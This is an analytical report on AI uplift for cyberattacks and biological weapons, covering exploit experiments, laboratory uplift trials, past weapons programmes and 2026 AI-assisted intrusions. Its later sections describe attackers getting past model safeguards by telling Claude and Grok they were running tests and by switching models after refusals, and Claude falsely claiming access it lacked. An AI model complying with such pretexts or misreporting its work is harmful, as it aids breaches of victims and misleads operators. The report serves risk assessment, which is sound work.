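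GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about \$1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12. None of the providers that Ament and colleagues used refused or blocked the work. Similar attempts on Chrome, which cost about \$100,000 in total, failed.

The \$1,000 is the cost of one more attack once someone has made everything work. Ament and colleagues spent over \$100,000 on the Firefox research, or about \$17,000 for each of six versions, including building a realistic test environment and running preliminary experiments. An attacker might not need to spend that much, but Ament and colleagues also had expertise that a novice would lack. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a competent group can attack cheaply and repeatedly, but weaker evidence that an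 amateur could start from nothing for \$1,000.

Even so, it made a recent judgement out of date. When GLM-5.2 was new, Dennison told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit. GLM-5.3, released in August, did this reliably against Firefox, which has 200 million users. It may still be well behind Mythos, as its failure on Chrome suggests, but it didn't need to match Mythos to exploit Firefox.

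Time has shrunk more than any other barrier here. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* describes earlier experiments with closed models and notes that building exploits used to be slow, specialised work. For the Firefox fixes in those experiments, Anthropic gives a median gap of 19 days, which is fast for the industry. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but that is still much longer than 48 hours.

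### The skill the user still needs

A low price doesn't help someone who can't direct the model. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), RAND, an American research institute, gave novices and more technical users up to eight hours to work on hacking challenges with leading chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots didn't improve participants' performance by a statistically significant amount, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

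In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude run commands on a computer. With Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than \$20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the operator only had to step in when a process hung.

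Between these tests, the models improved and also began acting on the computer themselves instead of advising a person. The results don't show how much each change contributed, but the change of role probably matters a lot, because a novice who receives good advice still has to carry it out and work out what went wrong. RAND's researchers typed the prompts themselves, so the claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a fairly safe one given how little they had to do. The reported time and cost may be slightly too low, since Sperisen and colleagues found one model building on progress that a different model had left on the target.

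A competition run by the training company Hack The Box gave a different result. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Experienced teams gained a good deal from AI, while less-skilled ones did worse with it. The teams that used agents may have differed from the others in other ways, and a company that sells training has a commercial interest in finding that skill matters. But the two findings are compatible if novices do best when they let the agent work without intervening. The user's skill hardly matters on tasks the agent can finish by itself, but harder tasks need someone who notices when the agent is on the wrong track.

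### Practice networks and real ones

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers built in a path to the end, which a real network may not have. The model also starts inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in.

Defenders who react would change the economics of repeated attempts in particular. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 50% chance that defenders notice and lock the attacker out for good. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt then gets in eventually with probability

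$$\frac{p}{1 - 0.5(1 - p)}$$

This is 18% for $p = 0.1$, K3's rate on the range, and 75% for $p = 0.6$, which Mythos Preview achieved. On an undefended range, both models would eventually get in, but the weaker one would cost more. Cheap attempts are therefore a poor substitute for skill against one alert target, but a good one for attackers who don't care which company they breach, because they can move on to the next after a lockout.

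Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI limited tokens, used only a simple harness for the time-horizon tests, and made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models. A motivated attacker with one target would tune all of this. Benchmarks may also be harder than crime requires. Sanabria (2026) points out in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that real attacks are much simpler than most competition challenges, because criminals want easy money and can still get it by exploiting years-old flaws. In September 2026 he had seen no rise in the use of previously unknown flaws. Ezra and Zhang (2026) say in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* that by then someone had already used a cheap open-weight model to break into hundreds of organisations through flaws disclosed days earlier.

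Nobody has measured the net effect of these errors. AISI had only two ranges when it tested Mythos Preview, and the model completed both. Sperisen and colleagues argue that useful tests now need people or systems that actively defend against the attack, which makes the tests more expensive to build and makes the results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges. Tests of attack alone also don't measure how the same models help defenders, who can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers do.

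The results are easiest to apply to targets that resemble the ranges. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Many schools, clinics and small firms have networks like that and can't afford staff to monitor them. A lag of four to seven months is the time they have to install updates and fix basic security problems before the skill to attack them costs a few hundred dollars. A bank with a good security team has longer, but the tests don't yet show how much longer.

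## Biology trials with human participants

A model that can operate a computer can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to work in a laboratory. Testing a model alone doesn't measure how far it lowers the expertise barrier in biology, so researchers try to measure this with uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. The results so far seem to conflict, because models outscore expert virologists on hard laboratory questions, yet in the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI finished the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices without it.

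### How an uplift trial works

The investigators recruit people with little relevant skill and randomly assign some of them to use AI models as well as the internet. The control group uses only the internet. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and the assessors don't know who had AI. Since assignment is random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI.

The definition of a novice varies between studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), the laboratory trial, accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, required at least one college course in biology but excluded anyone with a degree in it.

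Keeping AI away from the control group takes some effort because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network. Control participants could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube and read discussion forums, but they couldn't post questions or message anyone. The trial therefore measures how much AI helps people who already have the internet. Beam's developer defines danger in a way that is closer to how much a new model adds to older ones that anyone can already download, which this comparison doesn't measure.

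Trials can score answers to questions, written plans or physical work. They usually report a ratio:

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{\text{success rate with AI}}{\text{success rate with the internet only}}$$

An uplift of 2 could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, so readers need the underlying rates to interpret the ratio.

The results also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial cost \$1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). Developers released four new frontier models while it was running. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication, compared with three months for the median preprint.

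### Models against virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio released in 2025, contains questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

Three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on parts of the test on which o3 outperformed 94% of experts, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models at the time of the article scored 55 to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

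The experts' score sounds worse than it is, because each question lists 4 to 10 statements and a respondent has to identify every true one. If a question has six statements and someone judges each correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is $q^6$. The experts' score of 22% then corresponds to judging 78% of statements correctly, and the models' scores of 55 to 61% correspond to about 91 or 92%. The models are still clearly ahead, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

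Scores from different sources may also not be comparable. Hindustan Times reports that the test has 322 questions, while Beam's developer counts 279 and used only the 107 that don't need images.

Hindustan Times says AISI reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This finding does not show whether a novice could carry out those protocols.

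### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices can use this knowledge on computer-based tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had a technical background and could program, did longer tasks. Each of them usually did one task under one condition. Most of the models were from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

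AI had a large effect on the novices' accuracy, raising it by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they grow faster than the success rate.

Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. The table gives scores for three of them, including one on which the experts did better:

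| Questions | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 55 to 61% (latest models in the Hindustan Times article) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Lower than with AI | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |

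The comparison with experts may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Novices also often did worse than a model would have alone. Many checked the models' answers or were unsure which model to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred to the models more tended to score higher.

AI didn't help on a long virology design task, where the control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants only had to interpret it. This suggests much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding the right information. But the evidence is weak because the instructions accidentally left out a required section and some models refused to help.

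Safeguards didn't seem to hinder participants much. Of those with AI, 89.6% gave no indication of trouble getting past them. This is less informative than a direct measure of how often models refused, but it is consistent with how much the novices' scores improved.

### Written plans

In other trials, participants write a plan for an attack and experts grade it. These trials cover more of what an attacker would need than a set of questions does, but no one carries out the plans, so the grades are only experts' guesses about what would work.

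RAND and OpenAI ran the best-known early trials, both published in 2024. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use the internet with or without a model. Gupta and colleagues report that RAND used models from the summer of 2023 and found no statistically significant difference in the viability of the teams' plans. OpenAI compared people who had GPT-4 with people who had only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

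Developers have since run trials on newer models, mostly to decide which safeguards the models need. Anthropic's trials of its Claude models found that AI helped with written biology tasks, but Zhang and colleagues point out that some earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants.

| Trial | Model | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Models from summer 2023 | 15 teams | No significant difference |
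| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Biologists with doctorates | 1.97 times the internet-only score |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 33 people in a trial with biologists with doctorates | Score of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without |
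| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Unnamed pre-release model | 139 people with a little college biology | No material uplift |

The effects look larger in the later Anthropic trials, but those trials had expert participants as well as different models. Experts can ask better questions and spot more mistakes. Even so, the assessors in the Mythos Preview trial didn't consider the best plans fully viable.

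Gupta and colleagues ran the most careful of the trials with non-experts. One group wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI on another day, a second group had only the internet, and a third had AI from the start. This let the researchers measure separately how much AI helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. They decided beforehand to count uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both comparisons.

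In biology, the model gave expert-level instruction in 19% of the cases that experts rated, but the AI-assisted plans weren't materially better. Of the two panels of assessors, the one with the lower estimate put the average chance that an AI-assisted plan would lead to the delivery of a weapon at 7%. Amazon found material uplift for radiological weapons, but says it disappeared after changes to the model and its filters.

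These criteria reduce the risk of false alarms, but they could also miss real help. A model that was very useful for writing a plan from scratch but useless for revising one wouldn't meet them. Amazon also tested its own product and hasn't named the model, so it's hard to know how the result would apply to another company's model.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for a trial of AI assistance with hands-on biology, run by the non-profit Active Site. Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Earlier published studies of this kind had at most ten participants or lasted only a short time.

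The five tasks used a harmless stand-in virus to test skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure of success was whether a participant completed three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the stand-in virus. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants got no protocols, and their only training was in safety and a four-hour introduction to using AI. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

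The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Neither group was supposed to study the tasks outside the sessions. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
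| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. For regular attenders it is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, but this is one of several secondary results and leaves out 25 people who stopped coming or missed too many sessions. This result and the finding that the AI group succeeded about six days sooner are each moderate evidence that AI helped with growing cells.

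AI also seems to have helped people get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the last step of the DNA task, which weakens the case for treating progress through the steps as a sign of eventual success.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model after seeing the results. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so evidence from one task informs the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical new task of the same kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

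### What so low a completion rate can rule out

The trial shows clearly that few novices succeed, but because only nine people finished the core tasks, it gives a poor estimate of the ratio between the groups' success rates. Four successes out of 77 in the AI group are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%. That is well below the 40.4% that Hong and colleagues assumed for this group when they planned the trial, and the 27% that experts and experienced forecasters predicted. Models of that generation are therefore very unlikely to have enabled a quarter of such novices to finish within eight weeks.

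The trial doesn't rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances of success. The observed success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes both the uplift of about 2.1 implied by Hong and colleagues' planning figures and the uplift of about 2.3 implied by the forecasts. The forecasters overestimated how often novices would succeed, both with and without AI, but they may have been right about the ratio.

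Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial was too small to detect such an effect reliably. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, they would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would still have been only 73%.

The difference in percentage points is easier to estimate precisely. A standard calculation from the counts puts the upper limit of AI's benefit at about seven points. A future trial that found a gain of 15 points, an example from METR's essay, would therefore be strong evidence that something had changed. But a small gain in percentage points can matter if a single success could kill many people.

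The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because it provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. It was in other ways harder, because participants had only about 156 hours and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could keep going for a year. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences, so 5.2% isn't an estimate of how often a real attempt would succeed.

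### Why good answers didn't produce more successes

A lack of hands-on skill is the obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show good technique. But experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it takes hands-on skill, and more than half the control group managed it, so novices can evidently learn some practical skills from the internet within a few weeks.

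A later paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), analysed the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks and found that bad advice also played a large part. It looked at the DNA task, which begins with planning done entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested a mix of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, so the original count made most of the failures appear to come from the laboratory work.

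Rodriguez and colleagues went by what each person used in their last attempt:

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials but failed, 31 had a plan that couldn't have worked. Of the 29 who requested materials and had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If better advice had given everyone who requested materials a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, without any improvement in practical skill. That estimate is probably too high, since people who plan well may also be more careful in the laboratory.

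The 17 people who failed despite having a workable plan are evidence that practical skill remained a barrier too. The analysis covers only the AI group, so it can't show whether AI made planning better or worse than searching the internet did. SecureBio, which carried out the analysis with RAND, works on AI-related biological risk and created the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has some stake in showing that the test's results matter.

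It is harder to tell poor use of the models from poor advice. Benchmark questions are precise and written by experts. A novice may leave out an important detail, fail to recognise a wrong answer or not know what to ask next. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly gave plausible but wrong answers. Someone with more training would have caught some of them.

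About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. But participants who uploaded more images or used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is evidence that heavier use alone wouldn't have been enough, but participants who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit from using the models.

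Few people succeeded in the trial, so it could have missed a modest effect. The pooled estimate makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely. Even its upper limit of 2.62 is below the factor of about 3.5 by which AI raised accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based trial, although that trial used different tasks and participants.

The results therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Models can score higher than experts on well-posed questions and still give bad advice to a novice who describes a problem badly. One such mistake can ruin weeks of laboratory work. Bad advice and missing practical skill together explain the low success rate better than either does alone. Newer models may already give novices better advice, but they can do less about missing practical skill while a person has to do the work by hand.

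### What newer models might change

As of early November 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models in a physical laboratory. The models that participants used at the start of Hong and colleagues' study were about a year and a half old by then.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes found in the transcripts and handle badly written prompts much better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. This is reasonable, because bad planning stopped more people in the DNA task than failed laboratory work did. But a model that avoids those mistakes may still give bad advice later in a long project, and testing it on saved questions doesn't show what a person would do with its answers.

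Tests of newer models on realistic laboratory decisions give some reason for caution. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics work, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

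However, one-sentence hints showed that the models had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist might supply such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice wouldn't know it was needed. If this holds more generally, people with some training may gain more from current models than novices do. The test is small, though, with one run per task, and its answer key is what one laboratory decided, which may not have been the only good choice. Gamow Labs, the company that made the test, also builds its tests around tasks that are difficult for models.

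OpenAI has made a similar criticism of existing benchmarks. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, where experiments fail and observations conflict. Novices in a laboratory have to deal with this ambiguity too.

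The essay for METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check whether cheaper benchmarks are still informative. Developers would rely on the benchmarks between trials, and would tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial found a problem. The essay acknowledges that this works only when a developer can reverse its decision, which it can't do with an open-weight model. Given the general lags described earlier, open-weight models would have matched the trial's original models by about spring 2026, within a few months of its publication.

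Repeating the trial with the latest models would still leave out people with laboratory experience. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps them with physical work. They need less help, and the written-plan trials suggest that they may be better at using AI, so it could make them dangerous before it makes novices dangerous. METR says trials with experts would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

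## Past weapons programmes and recorded AI-assisted attacks

In the biology trials, novices had a few weeks and a ready-made laboratory. Past weapons programmes had years, and some had enormous budgets, so they offer evidence about whether a lack of skill still holds people back when they have enough time and money. For hacking, investigators have published details of real attacks that used AI. An attack is evidence about the skill barrier only if it's clear what the attackers could already do and what they left to the model.

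### Building a bomb from documents

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that people can't learn to make nuclear weapons from documents alone. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the paper's definition of explicit knowledge as anything people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy. Tacit knowledge is everything else, and people mostly learn it by working with someone who has it.

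The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi report that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

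Later programmes began with far more information than the Manhattan Project had. Spies had given the Soviet Union details of the American design, and some British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Even so, the Soviet Union took about four years after the war to test a bomb and Britain took about seven, whereas the Manhattan Project had taken about three. This fits the tacit-knowledge argument but doesn't prove it, because both countries were poorer than the United States and spent much of that time producing plutonium.

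MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if weapons design stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented. On this view, anyone who started again would have to rediscover part of the process, so a skill barrier can rise as well as fall.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which a laboratory at Livermore, California, asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. The laboratory judged their design workable, but nobody built it, and much of the work at Los Alamos had gone into the engineering. All three had doctorates in physics, so the experiment is poor evidence about what a novice could do.

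### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) makes a similar argument about biology, based partly on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She considers a lack of specialised knowledge the greatest barrier to making biological weapons. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another.

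The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced weapons, but it had trouble transferring knowledge between its own sites. After anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Although the new plant had the documents and some experienced staff, it needed several years to get the process working. Secrecy rules made such transfers harder by restricting what the programme's scientists could tell each other.

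Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, was wealthy and had its own laboratories and some scientifically trained members, including a virologist. It tried several times in the early 1990s to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without killing anyone. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

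Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, attributes such difficulties to intangible factors, including management, the organisation of work and the social environment. These constrained Aum much as they did larger programmes, and she finds that covert programmes suffer most because secrecy stops knowledge from spreading. An AI model could weaken that obstacle, since someone running an open-weight model privately can ask it for help without telling anyone. It would help less with poor management, and it can only respond to problems that its user notices and describes.

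The historical record probably makes the task look harder than it is. Aum's failures are well documented because its members were arrested and tried. A group that came close and then gave up would leave much less evidence, and a government whose secret programme succeeded has strong reasons not to disclose it. The record is also short. According to *Book review: Barriers to Bioweapons*, the book examines the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum programmes. With five cases, all from the twentieth century, it's hard to tell whether failures came from a lack of skill or from bad leadership.

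### The case that tacit knowledge matters less

Techniques that once took years to learn are often later sold as products or services. Laboratories can order synthetic DNA, pay a contractor to run an experiment, or buy kits for steps that graduate students once had to master. The supplier still needs the tacit knowledge, but the customer may not. Suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, so an attacker who relies on them faces a legal barrier instead of a skill barrier.

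Ouagrham-Gormley isn't convinced. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of an interview with her, new technologies, including AI, require new forms of expertise to solve the problems they create. Both sides may be right about the same kit, since it needs little skill while it works but somebody has to work out what went wrong when it fails.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, reject the assumption that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. Their argument has three steps:

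1. A Norwegian ultranationalist carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. He had no formal training in chemistry, so at least some dangerous laboratory work can be learned without an expert teacher.
2. Scientists have documented the steps for producing contagious viruses, so much of what people call tacit can be written down.
3. AI models can give a user this written knowledge when it's needed and help when something goes wrong.

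The June 2025 version of the paper adds that safety assessments underestimate the risk because they rely on imperfect benchmarks. It also reports that leading models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure, though this finding is based on the models' answers and not on anyone's laboratory work.

The Norwegian case refutes the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge argument, which holds that nobody could do such work from text alone. It doesn't show how many people would succeed, because Brent and McKelvey picked a man who had. Chemistry may also be easier to learn from text than biology, which would fit Aum's record of making a nerve agent but failing with anthrax. The second step is convincing that experts can write the instructions, but less convincing that newcomers can follow them. Harvard's Belfer Center nevertheless agrees with the third step.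 It expects models to replace some knowledge that used to take decades of experience, and considers this the most immediate risk from AI in biology.

Neither side usually says in advance what would change its mind, but their claims imply some tests. If people with no laboratory background or human teacher regularly completed a whole sequence of difficult work using only documents and a model, the tacit-knowledge argument would be wrong, or at least out of date. If newcomers kept failing despite correct advice, a good laboratory and plenty of time, Brent and McKelvey would be wrong. The low completion rate that Hong and colleagues found favours the tacit-knowledge side, but many of their participants were following bad advice, so it isn't a clean test of Brent and McKelvey's view.

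A fair test would also have to specify beforehand which steps require tacit knowledge. Otherwise, anyone could attribute a failure to missing tacit knowledge afterwards, and no result could count against the theory.

### Criminals and spies using Claude

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 includes a fairly clear case of a model replacing skill. Someone in Britain sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, for \$400 to \$1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't have built or fixed its main parts without Claude. In another case, one criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded \$500,000. Claude did work that would normally take a team, but it's unclear how skilled the criminal already was.

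The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 involved a more capable attacker. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it says the Chinese state sponsored. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, independent agencies hadn't confirmed the attribution, and the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation".

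Tangermann, in *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign. The hackers still had to choose their targets, get Claude to cooperate and check its claims, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the skill AI supplied. Claude sometimes reported access that it didn't have, which a novice might have believed.

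Only Anthropic could have written these reports, because outsiders can't see its users' prompts. But it chooses which cases to publish, and it benefits from those in which its model looks powerful and its monitoring works. The ransomware case would be stronger evidence if someone outside the company had assessed what the seller could do without Claude.

### Who was behind the attacks of 2026

Anthropic can't monitor open-weight models that attackers run themselves, but security companies sometimes recover the attackers' files and logs. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes one such find by Palo Alto Networks. The attackers used Cairn, a freely available harness for security testing, with GLM-5.2 and two DeepSeek models. They often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. None of the models refused,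 and they worked for 20 minutes to more than 50 hours at a time.

That was harder than it sounds, because these attackers had added their own attack tools to Cairn. For one target, they also supplied network addresses and shared passwords that someone must have gathered beforehand. Palo Alto Networks' researchers think AI increased the number of attacks but not their complexity, since most of the flaws were familiar.

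Other cases from 2026 are similar, as far as anyone can tell who was responsible.

| Attackers | Prior skill | What AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone Chinese-speaking operator, reported in July | High; describes himself or herself as a security researcher | Searched for known flaws and tried to exploit some | The autonomous attempts failed; some manual ones worked |
| One operator or a small team using Cairn, August and September | Probably high | Ran 25 operations | Got into, or took data from, 10 of at least 19 organisations |
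| Unknown attacker or attackers on South Korean banks, around the start of October | Unknown | Unclear, though they used an AI harness | More than 68,000 people affected |
| CyberCartel, reported in October | Established criminals, active since at least 2012 | Automated attacks on over 400 financial institutions | Stolen passwords and customer data; no independent confirmation of the damage |
| Vapor Panda, October | An espionage group linked to China | Planned intrusions and ran commands | Activity inside nine networks, out of more than 200 targets |

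The lone operator's case is the best evidence that skill still mattered. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) lists three attacks that an AI agent attempted by itself, all of which failed because of how the targets were set up. The operator manually stole data from one system and ran commands on another. The agent was useful mainly for choosing targets.

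Vapor Panda's operators also steered their agents at important points, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). Against one Greek government body, they gave the agent keys from an old copy of the body's mail directory. The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. At the rates AISI gives for its cyber tests, that many tokens would cost roughly \$17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro or \$1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6, both small sums for an espionage group.

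The South Korean attacks are the most likely exception to this pattern. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now makes hacking easy "for even those without special skills", though Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* notes that the authorities hadn't established what role AI played. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, the attacker had asked an AI tool to draft a CV for a security researcher, first giving a birth date that would make the person 19 and later an age of 26. The CV might be false, but if it describes the attacker, the attacks could be the work of a trained researcher rather than someone without special skills.

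Vapor Panda and the attackers of the banks both used ARTEX, another freely available harness. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that its developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but that copies still circulate. It also quotes a Google researcher who called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers, whereas CrowdStrike regards the group as spies. Investigators used to infer an attacker's skill partly from the quality of the attack, which gets harder when a model writes the commands.

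Experienced hackers seem to use AI mainly to attack more targets. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI, according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5. The groups like DeepSeek because it's cheap and has weak safeguards. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it believes costs hackers too much to run. Inference costs may therefore influence even state-affiliated groups' choice of model.

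CyberCartel reportedly used Claude, Grok and a Kimi model. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* says the group told the models they were in a test environment, and tried another model if one refused. The account comes from Straiker, a security start-up. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) cautions that the extent of the damage and who was responsible need independent confirmation.

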